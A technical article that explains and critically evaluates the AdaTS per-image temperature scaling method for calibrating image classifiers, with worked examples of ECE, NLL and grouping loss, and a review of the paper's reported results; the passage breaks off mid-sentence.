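# Sample-dependent adaptive temperature scaling: the calibration method of Joy, Pinto, Lim, Torr and Dokania

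## Confidence, calibration and the limits of a single temperature

Sample-dependent adaptive temperature scaling (AdaTS) is a method for correcting the confidence of a trained image classifier. It rescales the classifier's outputs by an amount that a small extra network computes for each image, without changing the classifier. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* as a refinement of ordinary temperature scaling, which rescales the outputs by the same amount for every image.

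Tom Joy, Francesco Pinto, Ser-Nam Lim, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania wrote the paper. Lim worked at Meta AI and the other four at the University of Oxford. Joy and Dokania also worked at Five AI, a British company that built software for self-driving cars. Joy and colleagues released a preprint in July 2022 and presented the work that month at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Baltimore. They published the final version in February 2023 at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Washington, in a special track on safe and robust AI.

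### Confidence and calibration

A classifier with K classes turns an image into K raw scores, called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier predicts the first class with confidence 0.84.

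A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. This matters whenever a person or a system acts on the model's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian-detection network is unsure. Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, because knowing that a single prediction was right or wrong isn't enough to tell whether 0.84 was the correct confidence for it.

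The usual measure therefore works with groups. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n predictions by confidence into M groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$, each covering an equal slice of the range from 0 to 1 (15 slices is a common choice). It then averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

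Most of a trained classifier's predictions fall into the top few confidence bins, so those bins dominate the expected calibration error (ECE). *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) therefore also reports AdaECE, which uses the same formula but sets the bin boundaries so that every bin holds the same number of predictions ($|B_i| = |B_j|$ for all $i$ and $j$).

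Negative log-likelihood (NLL) needs no groups. It looks at the probability that the classifier gave to the true class $y_i$ of each image $x_i$:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Negative log-likelihood is the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise in training. In expectation, it reaches its minimum only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones for each input. ECE can be zero even when they differ, as it is for a classifier that always predicts "cat" with 10% confidence when ten classes are equally common.

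### One temperature for every input

Guo and colleagues popularised temperature scaling as a way to calibrate neural networks. It divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Setting T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a higher temperature flattens them, and a lower one sharpens them. With the logits 4, 2 and 1, the top probability falls from 0.84 to 0.63 at T = 2 and rises to 0.98 at T = 0.5. As T grows without limit, the probability of every class approaches 1/K, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the top class approaches 1.

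Dividing the logits by a positive temperature T keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes a prediction. The order is preserved even if T differs from image to image, as long as it is positive, which is why AdaTS can leave a classifier's accuracy unchanged.

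To choose T, one runs the frozen classifier on a calibration set (labelled examples kept out of its training) and takes the T with the lowest NLL. This T is a compromise between examples. For the earlier logits of 4, 2 and 1, raising T from 1 to 2 increases the loss from 0.17 to 0.46 if class one is the true class, but reduces it from 2.17 to 1.46 if class two is. At the fitted temperature, such increases and decreases balance over the whole calibration set. This temperature is easy to find because, as Mattei and Loureiro show, the NLL is a convex function of 1/T, with a unique minimum if the classifier gets at least one calibration example wrong.

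Temperature scaling has a large effect for such a small intervention. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. They knew of no earlier use of the idea for calibration, though Mattei and Loureiro have since traced it to a statistical test that Cox published in 1958.

### Why a fitted temperature is usually above 1

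The standard explanation for overconfidence is that a network which already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce its training loss, the NLL, by pushing its confidence on them towards 1. It carries that confidence over to new images, on which it makes more mistakes. Mukhoti and colleagues, including Torr and Dokania, tracked this while training one network. Late in training, the NLL on test images rose, entirely because of images the network misclassified. The weights of its last layer also grew, which makes the logits larger. They proposed training with focal loss, $-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$, where p is the probability of the true class and γ is a chosen constant. This loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies correctly with high probability. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained with cross-entropy needed temperatures of 2.1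 to 2.8, while those trained with focal loss needed 0.9 to 1.2.

Overfitting may not fully explain overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof by Bai and co-authors that logistic regression, a far simpler model, is overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters.

Not all networks are overconfident. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the newest image classifiers of that time were among the best calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that a later generation is underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the networks they tested, classified 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly but was underconfident, with an ECE of 9.4%. A single temperature reduced the ECE to 1.6%. Correcting an underconfident network requires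 a T below 1, so "usually above 1" describes the kind of network that Joy and colleagues studied, ResNets trained in the ordinary way.

### The complaint against a single temperature

Joy and colleagues object that a T above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction. That helps when a wrong answer is given at 0.99, but it also lowers the confidence of a right answer given at 0.6, which was already too low. The average temperatures in their own networks were about 1.2 to 1.3. They want T to exceed 1 where the classifier is likely to be wrong and to fall below 1 where it is likely to be right. (One sentence in both versions of the paper reverses these two cases, but the derivation that follows it has them right.) Mukhoti and colleagues had remarked before 2022 that temperature scaling takes some confidence away from correct predictions, and they credited the point to a 2018 paper by Kumar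 and co-authors.

A single T below 1 has the same defect in reverse, since it raises confidence in every prediction, including the wrong ones. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks to recognise two lung conditions in X-rays from one hospital system and fitted a temperature for each pairing of network and condition. All four temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82. On X-rays from a different hospital, scaling with these temperatures raised average confidence in wrong predictions by about 3 to 4 percentage points in all four cases. ECE moved by less than one point, so someone who checked only ECE would have missed the increase.

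Even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets one in five of its 80% confidence predictions wrong, and no method can identify at test time which ones those are. The complaint, if framed in terms of right and wrong answers, would therefore apply to perfect calibration too. A sounder complaint is that two images can receive the same confidence although the classifier is much more likely to be right about one of them.

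Joy and colleagues support using a separate temperature for each image with a histogram of calibration errors over the CIFAR-10 images, which shows a wide spread. But they compute each image's error as the gap between its confidence and the accuracy of all predictions with similar confidence, so images with equal confidence get equal errors by construction. The histogram therefore shows only that the error varies with confidence, which a correction based on confidence alone could fix. A stronger case for per-image temperatures would need groups of images with the same confidence but different accuracy.

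### Two groups with the same confidence

Suppose a two-class classifier sees equally many easy and hard images, and for every image the logit of the predicted class exceeds the other logit by 4. With a gap g between the logits and a temperature T, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-g/T})$, which is 0.98 for g = 4 and T = 1. The classifier correctly classifies 99% of the easy images and 60% of the hard ones.

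Overall it is right 79.5% of the time, so it is overconfident by almost 19 points. Setting the confidence formula equal to an accuracy a and solving for the temperature gives

$$T = \frac{g}{\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)}$$

For a = 0.795, the best single temperature is about 2.95, which both minimises the NLL and brings the ECE to zero. The same formula, applied to each group separately, gives about 0.87 for the easy images and 9.9 for the hard ones.

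| Temperature | Confidence, easy images (99% right) | Confidence, hard images (60% right) | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for all | 0.98 | 0.98 | 18.7% | 0.84 |
| 2.95 for all | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0% | 0.51 |
| 0.87 easy, 9.9 hard | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0% | 0.36 |

At T = 2.95 the classifier counts as perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is 19.5 points too low on every easy image and 19.5 points too high on every hard one. ECE does not register these errors because they cancel. Before scaling, confidence was less than one point off on the easy images and 38 points off on the hard ones, which also averages 19.5, so the single temperature has not reduced the average error across the two groups. It is still an improvement. NLL drops from 0.84 to 0.51, because the unscaled classifier had a confidence of 0.98 on hard images that it gets wrong 40% of the time, which NLL penalizes heavily.

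The improvement from separate temperatures appears only in the last column. ECE is zero in both of the lower rows, so it does not show whether a classifier distinguishes the easy images from the hard ones or treats them all alike. A fall in ECE on real data does not prove that a method has learned this distinction either, since a better correction based on confidence alone could produce the same fall.

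In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study the general form of this problem, which they call "grouping loss". Expected NLL is the sum of a calibration loss, a grouping loss that arises when inputs share a confidence but differ in their true probabilities, and an irreducible loss due to chance. In the example, these contribute about 0.33, 0.14 and 0.36 to the unscaled NLL of 0.84. The single temperature removes the 0.33 of calibration loss, but only separate temperatures can remove the 0.14 of grouping loss. Grouping loss is hard to measure on real data because nobody knows the true probability for a given photograph, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues devised a way to estimate a lower bound. They detected grouping loss in standard vision and language networks, especially on data unlike the training data, so the two-group example exaggerates an effect that does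 occur.

Researchers have begun to choose their metrics accordingly. For example, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, use accuracy, NLL and the Brier score as their main measures and report ECE in an appendix. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and it also reflects grouping loss.

Guo and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier, but the fitted multipliers were nearly identical. They concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional", which seems to count against any more elaborate scheme. Their matrix scaling, with a parameter for every pair of classes, overfitted the calibration set badly, a danger for any method that fits many parameters to few examples. But all these corrections take only the logits as input. In the two-group example the logit gap is the same for every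 image, and if the logits themselves are also the same, no function of them can separate easy images from hard ones, however many parameters it has. The information has to come from elsewhere in the classifier, so AdaTS uses the features from which the classifier computes its logits.

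## How AdaTS predicts a temperature for each input

AdaTS leaves the trained classifier unchanged and adds two small networks. One compresses the classifier's features (the numbers it computes just before the logits), and the other turns the compressed features into a temperature. Both are trained on a calibration set.

### Why the temperature is not learned with the classifier

It would be simpler to give the classifier one more output, T, and train it together with everything else. Joy and colleagues argue against this by looking at how the training loss changes with T. For one example with true class k, the derivative of the NLL is

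$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial T} = \frac{1}{T^2}\Bigl(s_k - \sum_j p_j(T)\, s_j\Bigr)$$

The sum is the average logit, weighted by the scaled probabilities. (The formula in the paper lacks a positive factor, which changes the size of the derivative but not its sign.) When the prediction is right, $s_k$ is the largest logit and exceeds the average, so the derivative is positive and gradient descent lowers T.

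For the logits 4, 2 and 1 again, with T = 1, the weighted average is 3.65. If class one is the true class, the derivative is 0.35 and T falls. If class two is the true class, the derivative is −1.65 and T rises. Over many examples with these logits, the two effects cancel if each class is the true one as often as its probability implies, which is 84% of the time for class one. But a modern classifier gets nearly all its training images right, so T keeps falling until the confidence is also close to 1. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, for a single temperature, in the limiting case where the classifier makes no mistakes on the examples used for fitting, the NLL keeps decreasing as T approaches zero.

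Dividing the logits by a smaller T has the same effect on the probabilities as enlarging the last layer's weights, which ordinary training already does. A learned temperature would therefore be another way for the model to become overconfident.

Joy and colleagues derive this but report no experiment that trains such a network. The derivation also depends on the classifier fitting its training set almost perfectly. A classifier that still got many training images wrong would provide mistakes from which to learn a temperature.

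### From features to a temperature

The table shows how AdaTS processes one image. The sizes come from an example with a ten-class classifier that Joy and colleagues released with their software.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier | An image | 2,048 features and 10 logits |
| VAE encoder | The 2,048 features | A code of 16 numbers |
| Class Gaussians | The code | 10 log-densities, one per class |
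| Temperature network | The 10 log-densities | T |
| Softmax | The 10 logits, divided by T | 10 probabilities |

Joy and colleagues start from the features $\Phi(x)$ of an image x rather than its pixels, because the classifier has already extracted what it needs to tell the classes apart. Features are also simpler than images, so small networks can process them. Joy and colleagues assume that the features contain information about how reliable a prediction is. They cite the results of Guo and colleagues, but those corrections take logits as input, so the results are weak evidence about features. A better reason for the assumption is that the classifier computes the logits from the features, so the features contain at least as much information as the logits.

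AdaTS requires access to the classifier's internal layers, while single-temperature scaling needs only its output probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro show that dividing the logarithms of these probabilities by T gives the same result as dividing the logits by T.

AdaTS then passes the features $\Phi(x)$ to a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses data into a small code and reconstructs the data from it. For each image, the encoder outputs a normal distribution over codes, $q(z \mid \Phi(x))$. During training, the VAE samples a code z from this distribution, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the features from z. A VAE also has a prior, a distribution that the codes should follow overall. The prior is usually a single Gaussian centred on zero, but AdaTS uses one Gaussian for each class, with a mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviations $\sigma_k$ that it learns along with the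 network.

Joy and colleagues want common images to have codes near the centre of the prior, so that a low density indicates an unusual image. With a single Gaussian, the classes would share the space around one centre, and some might end up at the edge, where their ordinary members would look unusual. Separate Gaussians give each class its own centre.

The VAE cannot directly compute how probable the features are, because that would mean adding up the contributions of every possible code. It maximises a lower bound instead:

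$$\log p(\Phi(x) \mid y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid \Phi(x))}\bigl[\log p(\Phi(x) \mid z)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z \mid \Phi(x)) \,\|\, p(z \mid y)\bigr)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. Joy and colleagues use a Laplace distribution for it, which penalises the absolute difference between the original and reconstructed features. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the Gaussian of the true class y, so training moves the codes of cat images towards the cat Gaussian.

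However, the encoder never receives the label. Suppose a cat photograph has features much like a dog's. The bound favours a code near the cat Gaussian, but the encoder must give the photograph a code similar to those of real dogs with similar features. The code will therefore probably lie between the two classes or among the dogs.

AdaTS then computes the log-density of the code under every class Gaussian. For class k and a code with D numbers, this is

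$$\tilde q_k = \log p(z \mid k) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left[\left(\frac{z_d-\mu_{k,d}}{\sigma_{k,d}}\right)^2 + \log\bigl(2\pi\sigma_{k,d}^2\bigr)\right]$$

Apart from the logarithm, which is the same for every image, the log-density is minus half the squared distance from the centre of the class, measured in standard deviations, so it falls as the code moves away from the centre. Training needs the true label to choose a Gaussian in the bound, but the vector $\tilde q$ has a value for each of the K classes, so AdaTS can compute it for an unlabelled image. With ten classes, one high value and nine low ones suggest a typical member of a class. Two similar high values suggest an image between two classes, and ten low values suggest an image unlike the calibration data.

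Joy and colleagues call these values a "pseudo likelihood" of the image. They expect the values to avoid the known problems with the likelihoods of deep generative models, which can be high for images unlike any in the training data. The construction doesn't guarantee this, because the encoder can still place the code of an unfamiliar image near the centre of a class.

Finally, a small multilayer perceptron $g_\theta$ (a basic neural network) maps the vector to a temperature, $T = g_\theta(\tilde q)$. The vector is its only input, so two images with the same ten densities get the same T even if their features or logits differ. Predicting T for a new image requires only running the encoder, computing the densities and running the perceptron. The decoder isn't used.

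The paper leaves two details of this step open. It defines $g_\theta$ as a function that can output any real number, but a temperature must be positive. Ending the network with an exponential, for example, would ensure that. The paper also writes the code at test time as "$z = q(z \mid x)$", which could refer to a random draw from the distribution or to its mean. An image always gets the same temperature if the mean is used, but a random draw would make its confidence vary a little between runs.

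### Training the two parts together

For each calibration example, Joy and colleagues maximise the sum of the VAE's lower bound and the log-probability of the true label after scaling:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = \mathrm{ELBO}[\Phi(x)] + \log p_y\bigl(g_\theta(\tilde q)\bigr)$$

The ELBO (evidence lower bound) is the right-hand side of the earlier inequality, and $p_y(T)$ is the probability of the true class at temperature T. The second term is minus the NLL, which single-temperature scaling also uses to fit its T.

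Each training step takes a random batch from the calibration set, computes the gradient of the bound, draws codes, computes their densities and temperatures, and computes the gradient of the label term. Both gradients are then used to update all the new parameters together. The label term therefore affects the encoder and the class Gaussians as well as the temperature network, and it can move codes so that their densities are more informative about likely errors. The objective has no coefficient to balance the two terms, although the bound sums reconstruction errors over every feature and the label term is a single log-probability.

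The last line of the published algorithm subtracts these gradients from the parameters, but it should add them because both terms are to be maximised. Following the rule as printed would make the reconstructions and temperatures worse.

Joy and colleagues trained AdaTS using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 for 50 epochs (passes through the calibration set). For most datasets, this took less than a minute on one Titan Xp graphics card with 8 GB of memory. In comparison, they trained the CIFAR classifiers for 350 epochs.

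### What the label term teaches

If the network could use the label to set T for each example, it would lower T towards zero whenever the classifier was right, because that pushes the probability of the true class towards 1.

For a wrong prediction the best T is larger, but it need not be infinite. A finite best T is the value at which the derivative above is zero, where the logit of the true class equals the weighted average logit. Suppose the logits are 4, 3 and −1 and the true class is class two. The condition becomes $e^{5/T} = 4$, so the best T is 5/ln 4, or about 3.6. The probability of class two is 0.27 at T = 1, reaches a maximum of 0.38 at T = 3.6 and falls back towards 1/3 as T grows further, while the probability of class three keeps rising. If class three were the true one, its probability would rise with T without ever exceeding 1/3, so the best T would be infinite. The best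 T for a wrong prediction is infinite only if the logit of the true class is no higher than the plain average of the logits. Joy and colleagues describe maximum entropy, meaning equal probabilities for all classes, as the ideal for every wrong prediction, but this is right only in that case.

The temperature network doesn't take labels as input, so it can't apply these extremes to individual examples. It has to give similar temperatures to inputs with similar densities, and therefore learns a compromise between the temperatures that suit correctly classified inputs and those that suit misclassified ones. Suppose that for a group of such inputs the logits are 4, 3 and −1, and that the true class is class one 60% of the time, class two 30% and class three 10%. The T with the lowest NLL is about 2.7, which reduces the confidence from 0.73 to 0.54.

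Even this best T leaves the classifier underconfident by six points. A single T cannot match all three probabilities, and the NLL depends on all three, so the T that minimizes it need not make confidence equal accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro describe another way to choose a single temperature, by Clarté and co-authors, which sets T so that the average confidence on the calibration set equals the accuracy. In the example, that T would be below 2.7.

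The quality of the compromise also depends on how many mistakes the calibration set contains. Joy and colleagues report 95.5% accuracy for one of their networks on CIFAR-10, which means about 45 mistakes per thousand images. Single-temperature scaling uses these mistakes to fit one number, while AdaTS has to learn from them which combinations of densities are associated with errors. If some kind of image has no errors in the calibration set, the label term keeps pushing its temperature down, even if the classifier would make mistakes on a larger sample.

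Mattei and Loureiro warn of this danger when a single temperature is fitted to too few examples, and suggest either requiring T to be at least 1 or adding regularisation. AdaTS is meant to raise confidence on images that the classifier probably gets right, and the first remedy would prevent this. In AdaTS, only the smoothness of the network and the limit of 50 epochs keep the temperature from falling too low.

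### The evidence for using a VAE

The argument so far does not require a VAE. A network could predict T directly from the features, or from a simpler signal such as the gap between the two largest logits. Joy and colleagues justify using a VAE partly because they expect badly calibrated images to have codes of low density, and partly because they found that it "worked well". They illustrate the first reason with a picture.

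Joy and colleagues plotted the codes of CIFAR-10 images, class by class, with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points onto a plane while keeping neighbours close together. In the published plot, which shows the class "cat", images that contribute little to the calibration error are mostly near the centre of the cluster, and those that contribute a lot are near its edge. Misclassified images, marked with black crosses, lie far from the centre. The preprint has plots for cats and dogs, which they interpret in the same way.

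Distances on such a map are hard to interpret. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) that data with almost no separation between clusters can produce exactly the same plot as data with well-separated ones, because adding a constant to all the squared distances between points doesn't change the plot. They also prove that t-SNE cannot show how extreme an outlier is. In their test on 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the other records, while principal component analysis, a simpler linear method, kept most of the frauds apart.

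The plots of Joy and colleagues are therefore reasonable evidence that misclassified images tend to have different neighbours from typical images, but they cannot show how far apart the codes are. The temperature network uses densities in the original code space, so a histogram of those densities for correct and incorrect predictions would have tested the idea directly.

The colours show the same per-image errors as the paper's histogram. Those errors depend only on confidence, so the pattern from centre to edge could arise simply because the code reflects the classifier's confidence, which the logits already provide.

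The crosses don't have this defect, as they mark actual errors. But wrong predictions have lower confidence on average, so they too could lie at the edge for that reason. The paper also doesn't specify whether the "cat" plot contains photographs of cats or photographs that the classifier labelled as cats, and the difference matters. A cat that the classifier labels as a dog would naturally be far from the other cats, but nobody knows the true class at test time, so the image's code is useful only if it is far from the centre of the dogs. The best evidence would come from comparing right and wrong predictions with the same predicted class and confidence. If the wrong ones still had lower densities, the VAE would be supplying information that the confidence lacks.

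### Why accuracy stays the same for one model but not for an ensemble

As long as T is positive, AdaTS preserves the order of each image's logits, so it can't change the predictions of a single classifier. A negative T would reverse the order and make the classifier predict the class with the lowest original logit. Mattei and Loureiro count AdaTS among the nonlinear extensions of temperature scaling because its temperature depends on the input.

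A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks, so AdaTS can change the ensemble's prediction even if every T is positive and no single network's prediction changes. Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives class one a probability of 0.80 while another gives it 0.30. The average is 0.55, so the ensemble predicts class one. If AdaTS assigns the first network a temperature of 3 and the second a temperature of 1, the first probability falls to 0.61 and the average to 0.46, so the ensemble predicts class two.

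Joy and colleagues acknowledge this and call the effect on accuracy negligible. For ensembles of WideResNets, AdaTS changed accuracy from 96.35% to 96.37% on CIFAR-10, from 83.19% to 83.22% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.16% to 66.00% on Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes. Their preprint includes one larger change, from 52.94% to 53.91%, for an ensemble of ResNet-50s on corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

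The reported accuracy of some single models also changes, which should be impossible. On Tiny-ImageNet, a WideResNet trained with cross-entropy falls from 60.47% to 60.04% under AdaTS, and in the preprint a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 rises from 77.91% to 77.99%. Joy and colleagues don't explain these differences. A negative T on a few images could explain the fall but probably not the rise. Mixed-up runs or typing errors are more likely. In the same Tiny-ImageNet results, the spread in accuracy between runs grows from 0.17 to 1.06 points when a single temperature is applied, although a single temperature can't change any run's accuracy.

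## What the paper measured: calibration, corrupted images, rejection and unfamiliar inputs

Joy and colleagues tested AdaTS on two established image classifier designs: ResNet50, which has 50 layers, and WideResNet28-10, which has 28 layers, most of them ten times as wide as usual. They trained both on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The main text of the AAAI paper covers the WideResNet, while the second version of the preprint covers both networks. The results date from 2022 and 2023.

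For each network and dataset, Joy et al. used classifiers trained with cross-entropy, classifiers trained to minimise the Brier score, and deep ensembles. They repeated the first two with several random seeds but don't report how many. They ran the ensembles only once because an ensemble needs so many networks.

For the baseline, Joy and colleagues used a single temperature, searching between 0 and 10 for the value with the lowest ECE. Guo and colleagues had minimised the NLL instead, and AdaTS is also trained on the NLL. The comparison therefore changes both the number of temperatures and the quantity minimised. A single temperature fitted by NLL would have separated the two effects.

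### Calibration on ordinary test images

The table gives the ECE of the WideResNet in percent.

| Dataset | Classifier | Unscaled | Single T | AdaTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 2.15 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brier | 0.92 | 1.88 | 1.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 1.68 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 5.76 | 3.76 | 2.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Brier | 4.19 | 3.87 | 3.67 |
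| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 4.24 | 3.71 | 2.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 7.54 | 6.28 | 5.18 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Brier | 5.56 | 4.55 | 4.43 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Ensemble | 6.21 | 5.12 | 4.58 |

AdaTS has a lower ECE than the single temperature in all nine rows. In most rows, though, the single temperature provides more than half of the improvement. On CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the single temperature lowers ECE by 1.22 points and AdaTS lowers it by another 0.17.

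Many of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. For the cross-entropy WideResNet, the gain of 0.17 on CIFAR-10 is less than the standard deviation of the single-temperature result, which is 0.20. On Tiny-ImageNet the gain is 1.10, but the standard deviations are 2.43 for the single temperature and 1.40 for AdaTS. The network shows a clear difference only on CIFAR-100, where the gain is 0.81 and the standard deviations are 0.29 and 0.41.

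These standard deviations may make the evidence look weaker than it is. Some Tiny-ImageNet networks are much worse calibrated than others, which inflates both standard deviations even if AdaTS improves every network by about one point. If both corrections were applied to the same trained networks, the natural test is to calculate the difference in ECE for each network and see how much those differences vary. Joy and colleagues don't report them. The consistent direction across the nine rows is also some evidence for AdaTS, although the rows are not independent because each dataset's three classifiers share the same test images.

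On CIFAR-10, little calibration error is left to remove. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE above zero on a finite test set, because the accuracy within each group fluctuates by chance. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images have a confidence of 0.99, and the other 1,000 are spread evenly over ten groups with confidences near 0.7. Chance alone would then produce an ECE of about 0.4%. The ensemble's ECEs of 0.61% and 0.51% are close to that level, so the difference between them means little.

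The CIFAR-10 classifier trained with the Brier score is the only model in the table that was best left unscaled. Its ECE was 0.92 before scaling, 1.88 with a single temperature and 1.65 with AdaTS. The search range for the single temperature included T = 1, which changes nothing, so the search must have picked a value that did better on the calibration set but worse on the test set. A small calibration set could explain this, but the main text doesn't give its size. AdaECE, which differs only in its group boundaries, gives an error of 1.50 for the same unscaled predictions. That difference of 0.58 is more than three times the gain from AdaTS on the cross-entropy network.

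In the preprint, the largest ECE reduction for ResNet50 on ordinary test images is from 7.64 to 4.51, on Tiny-ImageNet with cross-entropy. This drop is about twice as large as either standard deviation (1.53 and 1.76). On CIFAR-10, ECE falls from 1.41 to 1.13, which is well within the variation between runs.

The ResNet50 results on CIFAR-100 appear to contain a copying error. For AdaTS, the preprint lists the same ECE (3.30 ± 0.50) and AdaECE (3.32 ± 0.47) for the networks trained with cross-entropy and those trained with the Brier score. The two sets of networks differ in accuracy by about two points, so a coincidence is very unlikely. At least one of the two results is probably wrong, and nothing in the preprint shows which. This apparent error and the Tiny-ImageNet accuracies that change when they should not are reasons to distrust small differences in these tables.

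The paper has no table of NLL, which, unlike ECE and AdaECE, could show whether AdaTS separates easy images from hard ones that have the same confidence. The baselines also do not include another method that gives each input its own temperature, or one that corrects confidence using the confidence alone. The preprint cites examples of both, including a method that predicts temperatures for individual pixels in image segmentation. The AAAI paper leaves experiments with an ordinary autoencoder and a multilayer perceptron to an appendix. They are directly relevant to whether AdaTS needs a VAE, but the main text gives none of their results.

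### Corrupted images

Covariate shift is a change in what the inputs look like while the classes stay the same. Joy and colleagues tested calibration under this shift on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which contain the ordinary test images with 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated weather, at several strengths. A good classifier should either keep its accuracy on these images or become less confident. The table shows the ECE of the networks trained with cross-entropy.

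| Test images | Network | Accuracy | Unscaled | Single T | AdaTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | WideResNet | 75.1% | 15.70 | 12.19 | 12.03 |
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet50 | 71.5% | 18.48 | 12.72 | 10.86 |
| CIFAR-100-C | WideResNet | 51.7% | 18.63 | 12.28 | 12.17 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet50 | 49.7% | 24.27 | 11.78 | 11.69 |

In three of the four rows, AdaTS improves on the single temperature by less than 0.2 points, with standard deviations mostly around one point. In the fourth, ResNet50 on CIFAR-10-C, the gain is 1.86. The standard deviation of that AdaTS result is 1.88, against 0.64 for the single temperature, so some networks must have benefited much more than others.

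The Brier-trained networks gain more, between 1.0 and 1.3 points in three cases out of four. The largest gain on corrupted images is for the ensemble of ResNet50s on CIFAR-100-C, where ECE falls from 11.36 to 9.15. This result is also the least trustworthy, because the ensemble's accuracy rose by almost a point at the same time, and the same ECE of 9.15 is listed for the CIFAR-10-C ensemble.

After AdaTS, the ECE is still between about 9 and 15 points across both networks and all three kinds of classifier. The WideResNet's 12.03 on CIFAR-10-C is roughly 16 times its ECE on clean images. If the network is overconfident at every level of confidence, an ECE of 12 means it is about 87% confident on average and right 75% of the time. Relying on this confidence would be badly misleading with either of the two corrections.

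Joy and colleagues also plotted AdaECE against the strength of motion blur. Error rises with blur for every method, but AdaTS has lower error than single-temperature scaling at every strength. This supports their claim that AdaTS helps under shift, but it doesn't show that AdaTS detects blur. AdaTS learns its temperatures from clean images, so it can respond to blur only if blur moves an image's features into a region where the temperature network gives a high T. Comparing the temperatures of clean and corrupted versions of the same image would have tested this directly.

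### Harder photographs and the temperatures they receive

The closest thing to such a comparison uses CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 new photographs that other researchers collected to resemble CIFAR-10. Joy and colleagues treat it as a harder sample of the same kind of data rather than a shifted one. On these images a single temperature reduced the ECE from 8.35 to 4.57, and AdaTS reduced it to 3.67. The standard deviation of the AdaTS result is 1.41, which is larger than its 0.90 gain over the single temperature.

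The AAAI paper doesn't name the network behind these figures. The rest of its main text reports WideResNet results, but in the preprint these figures are for ResNet50. The WideResNet had an ECE of 3.64 with a single temperature and 3.53 with AdaTS.

Joy and colleagues plotted separate histograms of the temperature T for correct and incorrect predictions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. On CIFAR-10, incorrect predictions generally received higher temperatures than correct ones, as intended, but on CIFAR-10.1 the temperatures were high for both. Joy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the new images and take it as evidence that AdaTS identifies hard examples.

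But the network still classifies 86% of the CIFAR-10.1 photographs correctly, and AdaTS was supposed to preserve confidence in those predictions. If right and wrong predictions get similar temperatures, AdaTS is acting much like a single temperature that happens to be higher for this dataset. That falls short of the original aim, but it is still useful, because the unscaled network is overconfident on CIFAR-10.1 and AdaTS raises the temperature without needing any indication that the data has changed.

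Another histogram groups the CIFAR-10 temperatures by class. Animals typically received higher temperatures than objects such as cars, which fits the idea that animals are harder to tell apart. A much simpler method with one temperature per predicted class could produce the same pattern.

For the last of these tests, they averaged the features of all the images in each class and moved in a straight line from one average to another:

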